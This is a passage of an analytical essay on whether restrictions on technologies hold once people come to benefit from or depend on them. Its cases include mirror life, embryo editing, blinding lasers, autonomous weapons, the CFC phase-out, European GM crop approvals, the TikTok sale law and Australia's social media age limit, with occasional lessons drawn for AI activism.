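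It also has little influence on people who do not care what climate scientists think. Gernot Wagner, who used to run Harvard's geoengineering programme, warned that when responsible researchers stop, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas" (quoted in Temple, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). In 2021 and 2022 an independent researcher in Britain ran two secret experiments with equipment costing less than $1,000. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, released particles over Mexico in 2022 and sold carbon credits. Each flight carried less than 10 g of sulphur. Harrison says that Mexico banned such experiments in January 2023.

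Make Sunsets had raised $750,000 by the time Harrison wrote that year, too little to buy much political influence. Investors have since put far more into Stardust, a start-up that hopes to sell its particles and equipment to governments. Stardust has a strong interest in opposing a ban, but it still has no large group of customers who would miss its product. If governments began to rely on such a company to keep temperatures down, a ban would become much harder.

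Both cancelled tests were university projects. Harrison suspects that a large company that had already invested in a technology would have been less sensitive to protest. He suggests that the best time to protest against AI may therefore have been the 2010s, when, by his account, universities dominated AI research.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these reversed.

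In December 2024, 38 experts recommended in *Science* that nobody create mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and other organisms that prey on bacteria, so a mirror bacterium might evade them all. The group could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts*.

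Some members of the group were giving up their own plans. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had started working towards a mirror cell around 2018. According to Mint, Kate Adamala was one of four lead researchers on a major US National Science Foundation grant for this work.

But they did not have to give up much. Adamala and John Glass have spent much of their careers trying to build synthetic cells, and can continue to do so with ordinary molecules. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but the experts who wrote in *Science* thought chemists could make them without mirror bacteria. In the earlier formula, $V - S$ was small because the substitute was worth almost as much as the technology.

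Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image biological systems, told Chemistry World that he supported a cautious approach but did not expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Banning such a bacterium would therefore have little effect on his work, but banning the components he studies would seriously restrict it. Some of those components could also be steps towards a mirror bacterium, so if researchers resist restrictions on mirror life, the dispute will probably be over which components to include. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for limits on work aimed at mirror organisms but argues that useful mirror molecules should stay legal.

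Mint lists five conditions that it thinks made the pause possible:

- The field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain.
- No company or investor had put money into making mirror organisms.
- There were few enough researchers for them to reach an agreement.
- No government was counting on beating its rivals to the first mirror organism.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

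Only the second and fourth conditions concern beneficiaries outside science. Mint argues that if any of the five had been missing, some scientists might still be trying to make a mirror organism, but one case cannot show that each condition was necessary.

The pause has not been tested much either. The *Science* group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody could have made one by 2026 even without a pause. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report from the think tank RAND, says some scientists may try to create mirror life regardless, because they disbelieve the warnings, think they can control the risks, or want a weapon. RAND recommends that governments act before anyone makes the first organism, because it may be impossible to contain.

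### What governments had decided by October 2026

The clearest decision so far is a United States policy, dated 20 July 2026, that ends federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a microbe more harmful in specified ways. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) quotes a footnote that extends the prohibition to the "creation of mirror organisms". The policy is due to take effect in mid-November, according to *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026).

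The United States Government (2026) declares that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". It tries to stop that research mainly by withholding money. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Most American biologists could not ignore that threat, unlike a billionaire with a private laboratory.

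A Chinese report on the policy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says the administration also wants to control privately funded research but would need Congress's support to do so. By September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it.

International bodies have so far mostly offered advice. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that mirror cells could be catastrophic in some scenarios, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site KZ24. British government advisers were less certain, the article says, because a reversed structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

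### When researchers object

The American policy covers research on both mirror organisms and dangerous microbes. Hardly anyone is still trying to build a mirror organism, and Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virus research, called that part of the policy "excellent". Many more scientists study dangerous microbes, and some of them are furious about the policy.

虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also halted some antibody research not directly connected with pathogens. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, complained that it was so unclear that it could prove too lax or too strict.

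Researchers had reasons beyond self-interest to object. Research on tuberculosis could save lives, whereas even the scientists who once wanted to make mirror bacteria saw little benefit in them. It was also reasonable to complain about vague rules. But researchers would probably have objected less if the government had prohibited a few specific experiments and allowed everything else, as Berg's group did in 1974.

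Researchers will often give up a single experiment, or one way of reaching a goal, especially if they helped choose the restriction and can keep their laboratories and grants. They resist when a ban threatens to close their field, or is so vague that they can't tell whether it will. The 40 projects remain suspended despite the objections. A government that funds research can stop it without the researchers' consent.

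## Do restrictions hold once new beneficiaries appear?

Few people came to need cloning or sterile seeds after governments restricted them, so those cases can't show whether a ban survives once people have a strong reason to want what it forbids. Heritable genetic changes and new weapons are better tests, because some people did come to have a lot to gain from them.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

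Mitochondria are small structures that supply a cell with energy. They carry 37 genes, separate from the 20,000 or so in the nucleus, and children inherit them only from their mother. Faults in these genes can cause muscle weakness, heart failure and death in infancy. A woman who carries such faults may have mild symptoms, or none, and still lose several children to them.

Mitochondrial donation combines the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg. In the version developed at Newcastle, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and the donor's egg with the father's sperm, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. The child gets more than 99 per cent of its DNA from its parents. A daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, so the change is heritable.

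British law barred clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA. When Parliament revised the law in 2008, it let ministers make an exception for techniques meant to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, subject to a further vote. Several years of scientific reviews and public consultation followed. Supporters of the exception included doctors at Newcastle, families who had lost children, and the Lily Foundation, a charity named after a baby who died of the disease. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved it by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

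Researchers estimated that about 2,500 British women of childbearing age were at risk of passing on the disease. Many could use a donor's egg, but the child would not be genetically theirs. Others could have their embryos tested, but testing can't help a woman whose eggs all carry mostly faulty mitochondria. In the earlier formula, $V - S$ was large for a small number of people, and their doctors knew who they were.

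The exception for mitochondrial donation was narrow. The fertility regulator must approve each patient, and clinics still may not implant an embryo whose nuclear DNA they have edited. The government defined "genetic modification" as changes to nuclear DNA, which excluded mitochondrial donation. This definition was convenient, but it gave Parliament a clear limit on what to allow.

More than ten years after the vote, Britain still forbids designer babies, which opponents had warned would follow. Once the families had what they needed, they had no reason to campaign for nuclear editing, so the exception removed the most sympathetic case for repealing the wider ban. Australia passed a similar exception in 2022, known as Maeve's Law after a young girl with mitochondrial disease.

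### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Because the girls' father carried HIV, he tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. But clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, which was safer, so the editing gave the parents little additional benefit.

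Advocates of reproductive cloning had hoped that opposition would weaken once the first cloned child existed. The closest test of that idea is the birth of the gene-edited twins, after which opposition hardened. In 2019, scientists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in China.

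Uber's early customers could tell politicians what they would lose under a ban. He Jiankui's patients were anonymous and never campaigned, and nobody could show that the twins were better off. One breach of a ban therefore does not create a constituency for the technology, at least if its intended beneficiaries did not need it.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

In 2025 investors began to fund companies that might try again. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American start-ups that were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics.

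Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30m, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian parenting site Bibaleze.si. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, OpenAI head Sam Altman, and Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin. The founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company does not currently plan to implant embryos and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering a clinical trial.

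Origin works in New York with embryos donated by couples whose families have life-threatening genetic disorders. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which editing tools might correct the faults, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The work is at a very early stage.

Both companies present the potential market as enormous. Armstrong speaks of more than 300 million people living with genetic diseases, and Tie of hundreds of millions. But editing an embryo would not treat any of those people, who have already been born, and most couples at risk can have their embryos tested instead. A parent with one copy of the Huntington's mutation passes it to half of their embryos on average, so the chance that at least one of four embryos is free of it is

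$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%.$$

For two carriers of cystic fibrosis, the figure is above 99 per cent, though an embryo may still fail to implant. Editing would matter most to couples who can't produce an unaffected embryo, for example because both have cystic fibrosis themselves. Such couples are rare, but they could become persuasive campaigners, as the families in Britain did. A married couple who donated embryos to Origin have already told NPR of their hope for healthy children.

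Companies may also hope to sell enhancement, which has a much larger potential market and many more opponents. Undark reports that about 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss human reproduction, and that some were interested in engineering smarter and stronger children as well as preventing disease. The organisers wanted investors, companies and prospective parents to meet, which is an early step towards building a constituency.

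The American ban is unusual because it expires. Since December 2015, Congress has included in each year's budget a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of an embryo with a heritable genetic change. The clause also covers mitochondrial donation. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

The companies could therefore campaign against the clause every year. Tie argues publicly that it may be time to reconsider the ban. Preventive has reportedly looked at doing early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. A company that can go abroad has less need to change the law at home. In 2016, a New York doctor went to Mexico to carry out mitochondrial donation for a Jordanian couple.

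Like the investors in commercial geoengineering, the backers of embryo editing have money at stake but no customers yet. They also lack the support of their own industry. In May 2025, three bodies representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Gene-therapy companies want to treat patients who are already alive, and another scandal could harm that business.

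### Blinding lasers

A laser can destroy a retina from hundreds of metres away. In 1988 Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers as weapons against people, but the proposal failed. According to a legal review in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the failure suggested that few governments wanted such a rule. Governments had also accepted, according to the review, the military use of lasers to measure distances and find targets, even if this sometimes blinded soldiers.

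By 1995 several armies had much more to lose. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning group, reported that the United States had spent over $400m on laser weapons by some estimates and had at least five prototypes. The military sent two to the Gulf War but did not use them. Other reports described programmes in France, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Germany, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87. Drollette (2014) recalls the American justification that blinding people was no worse than burning them with napalm or blowing them up.

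Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American laser programmes in May 1995, when the US government still opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons. One was the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser powered from a backpack. The Army said it was for disabling optical equipment. But Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that a 1994 internal legal review showed it could also burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away.

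The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the Army had ordered 20 of these units that August and planned to buy more. Within weeks the defence secretary, William Perry, banned the development of lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October the Pentagon cancelled the weapon, on which the Army had spent $23m. The same month, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately.

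The protocol forbids armies to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not forbid them to develop such lasers. Armies kept their rangefinders and the lasers that guide bombs. Blinding someone by accident while attacking optical equipment remained legal.

They kept dazzlers too, which temporarily impair sight. Human Rights Watch (1998) suspected that the Pentagon was turning some of its old blinding weapons into dazzlers whose blinding effect was merely harder to notice. It named the Saber 203 as one of these weapons. Ten years after the ban, the US Air Force had a Saber 203 dazzler that fitted into a rifle's grenade launcher and had a range of 300 metres, according to StrategyPage's *USAF Laser Dazzler* (2005).

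Blinding lasers were easier to ban in 1995, when armies had prototypes and contracts, than in 1988. The beneficiary explanation predicts the opposite. The ban was easier in 1995 partly because the rule was much narrower and let armies keep almost every use of lasers they valued.

### Autonomous weapons before Ukraine

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners who hoped to repeat the success of 1995 formed an international coalition against "killer robots" in 2012, and governments began discussing these weapons under the same convention in 2014. UN Geneva (2025) says no army was using them in a conflict at the time.

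Writers disagreed even about whether fully autonomous weapons existed yet. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which offered the ban on blinding lasers as a model, said they did not. The legal scholar Crootof, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), claimed that they did. She also argued, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), that campaigners were ignoring crucial differences between the two weapons.

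One difference is that armies expect to gain more from autonomous weapons than they did from blinding lasers. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), supporters of autonomy say it can save soldiers' lives, react faster than any human and keep a weapon working when the enemy jams its radio link. Armies can use a dazzler instead of a blinding laser for many purposes, but a remote-controlled drone can't replace an autonomous one if its operator has lost contact.

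The convention also works by consensus, so a single government can stop a new rule. In 2016 its members set up a group of experts, which produced 11 guiding principles but no treaty. A review conference in December 2021 failed to agree to start negotiations, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### How military use grew

In Ukraine, both sides jam satellite navigation and the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself has become much more valuable. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that people chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could keep tracking its target and strike it without contact with its operator.

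By May 2026 Ukraine was launching Hornet drones towards an area over 100 miles away, where the drones found and tracked vehicles on their own, according to experts cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Asia Times, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the drone used AI to determine where and when to strike.

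Ukraine's defence ministry counted 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, as Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. These figures cover all drones, including those flown by people, so they show how much Ukraine depends on drones but provide little evidence about autonomy.

It is still hard to say how common autonomous attacks are. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, says that autonomous weapons are operating in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. Creutz wrote in May 2026 that it remained unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon had ever killed anyone. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to need operators for years, partly because one that flies far on its own may attack the wrong people. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a person sends a drone to an area and the drone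 picks out a truck there, observers will disagree about whether that counts as autonomous.

### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

By 2026 many governments supported a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that soldiers can't use lawfully and regulate the rest. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes prohibiting weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limiting where, for how long and against which targets armies may use the others. In October 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations.

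The convention's members met in Geneva in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

Governments agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that their experts may recommend whether it should be binding. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) complained that this meant another two years of delay, and Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

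Governments never restricted autonomous weapons, so these talks can't show whether a restriction would have lasted. They do show that acting before countries depend on a technology isn't enough to secure a treaty. Russia and the United States resisted one because they expected to want these weapons.

### Names, exceptions and renewals

| Case | Could one name the new beneficiaries? | Did a narrow exception satisfy them? | Did the restriction need renewal? |
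|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Yes, families and their doctors | Yes | No |
| Embryo editing in the United States | Investors and a few couples | Nobody has offered one | Yes, every year |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, armies with prototypes | Largely, since they kept other lasers | No |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, the major military powers | The two-tier plan has not satisfied them | There was no restriction to renew |

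Being easy to identify helped the British families, because a member of Parliament could meet a mother who had lost her children. It hurt the makers of blinding lasers, because Human Rights Watch gave the public something specific to object to when it named secret weapons programmes.

A narrow exception seems to work when people can separate the use they want from the use others fear. Mitochondrial donation could be separated in this way because mitochondrial genes lie outside the nucleus. The laser protocol distinguishes permanent from temporary blindness, though dazzlers make that distinction less clear. With autonomous weapons, an army could update software that finds trucks so that it finds people, without building anything new, and other governments would struggle to check.

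A restriction that must be renewed gives its opponents regular chances to end it. If, for illustration, a budget clause had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each annual renewal, it would have about a 60 per cent chance ($0.95^{10}$) of surviving ten. The American clause has lasted that long, which is mild evidence that few members of Congress want to be responsible for removing it.

A permanent rule avoids that risk but may outlive the reasons for it. A writer in Just Security objects to the laser ban because doctors may one day be able to treat the blindness it was meant to prevent.

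Whether a restriction holds also depends on what happens if negotiators fail to agree. Australia and its allies needed wide support to loosen the moratorium on sterile seeds, but in Geneva the supporters of a rule needed everyone's agreement, so Russia could block it by refusing.

### Was usefulness the real cause?

New beneficiaries may appear simply because a technology gets better. If so, governments relax a restriction because the technology has become worth having, and the beneficiaries' lobbying is a side effect of the improvement. One would then expect countries that find a technology equally useful to regulate it similarly, and to relax their rules once it has proved useful.

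Mitochondrial donation does not fit well with the idea that restrictions give way once a technology has beneficiaries. It would be just as useful to an American family as to a British one, but Britain allows it and the United States does not. Parliament also changed the law before anyone had shown that the technique worked in patients, relying on what doctors expected and families asked for. Newcastle did not report its first eight babies until July 2025, ten years after the vote. Organised families can't be the whole explanation either, since the United States has affected families and patient groups too. But British ministers already had the power to grant an exception, while Congress would have to rewrite a clause that covers every heritable change, including the ones most people fear.

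Blinding lasers are better evidence that usefulness matters. When the Pentagon cancelled its laser, a spokesman said it had little real value and that the backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. But the Army had ordered 20 two months earlier, and an Army official quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed the "public stigma of laser weapons". Both men had reasons to favour their explanations, since cancelling a bad weapon is less embarrassing than giving in to campaigners, and an Army manager would rather not admit that his weapon was bad. The laser probably was clumsy, which would have made it harder to defend. Lasers have since become much lighter, but no government appears to have campaigned to repeal the ban.

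Autonomous weapons became far more useful between 2021 and 2026, largely because of jamming. Yet the talks got slightly further, since governments agreed in 2026 to work on an instrument, which they had not done in 2021. On either explanation, the talks should have got harder. The weapons' visible use in Ukraine may have frightened as many governments as it attracted.

Not all the countries that relied most on drones opposed a treaty. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. The two-tier plan would probably leave many of Ukraine's attacks on vehicles legal, and Ukraine needs the goodwill of European governments that favour the plan. The United States opposed binding rules, although it was not fighting for its survival.

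A restriction comes under pressure only once the technology is useful to somebody, but usefulness alone does not determine whether governments relax it. Embryo editing may show more clearly whether usefulness matters more than having organised, identifiable beneficiaries. If it becomes safe and usefulness matters more, governments will presumably allow it for any couple who would benefit. If organised, identifiable beneficiaries matter more, the first exception will probably be for couples who have no other way to have a healthy child of their own, and governments may not extend it for a long time.

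## Have technologies been restricted after firms and users came to depend on them?

Governments have restricted technologies that were already in wide use. That should rarely be possible if restrictions succeed mainly because nobody depends on a technology yet. Governments have almost eliminated a family of chemicals used in refrigerators around the world, and Australia has made platforms close millions of children's social media accounts. Two other cases are less clear. European governments stopped approving engineered crops in the late 1990s, while American farmers were planting them on millions of hectares. In 2024 the United States Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although the company claimed 170 million American users.

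### Spray cans first, refrigerators later

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable gases that manufacturers used to propel the contents of spray cans, cool refrigerators, blow foam insulation and clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

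Spray cans accounted for about half of CFC use at the time and were the easiest use to replace. A deodorant maker could switch to a different propellant, a pump or a roll-on stick. Consumer pressure made some American companies give up CFCs before the law required it, according to an account quoted in *What does it take to ban a thing?*, an online essay by a self-described non-expert. The United States banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway soon did the same. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison guesses that protest raised the chance of these national bans by 5 to 25 percentage points.

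The use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak. The industry estimated that Americans owned well over $100bn of equipment that relied on CFCs. CFC makers had much less at stake. According to the essay's sources, 18 companies made most of the world's supply in the early 1980s. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the supply but earned only 3 per cent of its revenue from CFCs.

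Mancur Olson would have expected 18 companies to organise easily, and they did resist further controls for about a decade. DuPont changed its position in 1986. American producers had already lost their aerosol market while European producers had kept theirs, so a worldwide limit would hurt DuPont's European rivals more. DuPont could also hope to sell those rivals the replacement chemicals. According to the essay, European governments resisted until companies such as Britain's ICI had their own substitutes.

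In 1986 DuPont had only promising candidates for substitutes, which it said could reach the market in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. The prospect of a substitute made a treaty possible, and the treaty then gave companies a reason to finish developing one. The essay gives the impression that the substitutes came before the treaty. It also credits Greenpeace's "GreenFreeze" refrigerator, which used hydrocarbons. That refrigerator may have sped up the phase-out, but governments had already agreed to one when Greenpeace's engineers built the prototype in 1992.

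### The Montreal Protocol

Governments reached a fairly modest first agreement in Montreal in September 1987. Richer countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the century. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to the start of 1996. Harrison thinks protest raised the chance of the stricter rules by 1 to 10 percentage points.

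The treaty controlled production and trade, so households could keep their working refrigerators. Asthma inhalers kept their CFCs until drug companies had reformulated them, and many American patients then paid more because the new inhalers were under patent. Governments later extended the treaty to methyl bromide, a gas that strawberry growers used to sterilise soil. American growers said they had no good alternative, and in 2005, when richer countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its earlier use. The exemptions shrank over the next decade as growers found other methods.

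Poorer countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs. China and India would not join the Montreal Protocol on its original terms because they were just beginning to equip hundreds of millions of homes with refrigerators. In 1990 richer countries set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching, and both countries joined within two years. The fund has since spent more than $4bn. Without it, China and India could have built a large CFC industry outside the treaty.

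Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. Some producers have cheated. Emissions of one CFC rose again after about 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the scientists published their findings.

### Engineered crops in Europe and America

American farmers began planting engineered soybeans on a large scale in 1996. The plants survived a common weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field without harming the crop. By 1999 more than half of American soybeans were engineered, and worldwide sales of engineered seed had risen from about $75m in 1995 to $2.3bn.

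The first shipments of engineered soybeans reached Europe in the same year that Britain linked mad cow disease to human deaths. The two were unrelated, but shoppers had just learned to distrust official assurances about food, and the soybeans offered them no obvious benefit. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to engineered crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Supermarkets took engineered ingredients out of their products.

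The European Union approved no new genetically engineered crops between October 1998 and May 2004, a pause known as a de facto moratorium because no law suspended approvals. In June 1999 five member governments, enough to block a decision, said they would oppose new approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

Harrison estimates that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. This is a personal judgement, although he studied this case in more depth than his others. He concludes in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that activists can overwhelm corporate interests. Monsanto spent about $5m on a single advertising campaign in 1998 to try to win Europeans over.

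But most of those interests were outside Europe. Spain was the only member state growing a significant amount of engineered maize, on about 20,000 hectares, and its farmers could continue because the moratorium affected only new approvals. European livestock farmers depended on imported engineered soya for feed, but the Union had approved it in 1996 and imports continued throughout the moratorium. Cheesemakers kept using an enzyme from engineered microbes. Europe mostly restricted what Europeans were not yet using, so the case fits the beneficiary explanation better than the size of the seed industry would suggest.

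In 1992, years before farmers were growing these crops, American regulators decided that most engineered foods needed no special approval. The farmers' dependence was at first a result of lenient rules rather than the reason for them, though it may later have helped to preserve those rules.

Monsanto's wheat is a closer comparison. It had the same resistance to weedkiller as the company's soybeans, but the United States exported about half its wheat, and buyers in Europe and Japan said they would refuse the modified variety. Many growers feared losing those customers. In 2004 Monsanto shelved the wheat but kept selling the soybeans. Farmers had not yet planted the wheat commercially, so none had to give it up. Shoppers might have objected more to the wheat even if farmers had already adopted it, because wheat goes directly into bread, whereas most soya feeds animals.

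Europe resumed approving engineered crops in 2004, but few farmers had experience with them or much reason to demand them. In 2018 Europe grew them on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. When a restriction lasts several years, the technology may still lack a group of users to press for it after the restriction formally ends.

### TikTok changes owners

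American officials worried that the Chinese government could make ByteDance, which owns the short-video app TikTok, hand over data about Americans or alter which videos the app's algorithm showed them. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would risk fines of up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850bn for its 170 million American users.

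TikTok tried to mobilise its users, as Uber had done in New York. On 7 March 2024 it showed many of them a notice urging them to call Congress, and calls flooded congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0. Some members took the calls as evidence that a foreign-owned app could influence American politics. The full House passed the bill by 352 to 65, and the Senate later approved it by 79 to 18 as part of a foreign aid package.

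The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went dark the following night but returned within a day, because President-elect Donald Trump had promised to delay enforcement. He delayed it by order on his first day in office and issued four more such orders during the year. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. The later delays therefore had a weak legal basis, but hardly anyone had a strong enough interest in enforcement to challenge them in court.

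The dispute ended on 22 January 2026, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations and the app stayed available to Americans. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the venture, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 per cent. The venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. Whether this removes Chinese influence is debatable.

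### How much did TikTok's users matter?

TikTok's users failed to stop Congress from passing the law, but they probably helped to stop Trump from enforcing it. He had tried to ban the app in 2020, but by 2024 he was using it to campaign, and he later said he had a warm spot for it because he thought it had helped him with young voters. Several Democrats who had voted for the law also asked for more time as the deadline approached. Members of Congress had voted for a sale that might happen nine months later, but enforcing the law would have meant immediately taking the app away from people who were using it.

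Other interests favoured a delay. ByteDance had wealthy American investors, including Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor. Trump was negotiating with China over tariffs, and the Chinese government could block the export of the algorithm. Users' influence is hard to separate from these motives. Public support for a ban had also fallen, from 50 per cent of American adults in March 2023 to 32 per cent in the summer of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center.

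Having many users doesn't always protect an app from a ban. In June 2020, two weeks after Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly battle on their border, the Indian government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok had roughly 200 million users in India. Instagram launched its own short videos there within days, and the ban was still in force five years later. TikTok had about as many users in the United States, and they had similar alternatives. But India acted immediately, during a national crisis, while the American process gave users, investors and politicians almost two years to look for a way to avoid a ban.

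TikTok's owner and users both benefited from the app, but the users had little reason to care who owned it, so the settlement could satisfy them while taking control away from the owner. A law banning short videos altogether would have made such a settlement impossible.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch some videos without logging in. Before the ban, 96 per cent of Australians aged 10 to 15, or nearly two million children, used social media, according to a government-commissioned study cited in *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

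Platforms had suspended or deactivated more than five million accounts by November 2026 under Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, according to Mediafax's report on the court case over the law, *Reddit contestă interdicția rețelelor sociale pentru copiii sub 16 ani din Australia*. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so the total is a poor measure of how many children left the platforms.

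Surveys are more informative. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the regulator that enforces the law, compares children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, or by about a fifth. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to a Korean television report by 정 and 신, in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*

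Independent researchers found much the same. In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms. They also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, who should differ only in whether the law applies to them, and found no clear difference in use.

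That result can't rule out a useful effect. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a drop in daily use from 90 to 45 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a much smaller one. Daily use did fall from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The BMJ Group points out that the sample was also concentrated in New South Wales and that the study relied on teenagers' own reports.

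Most children who kept their accounts did not have to trick the platform. Half of those who still had an account told the eSafety Commissioner that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent.

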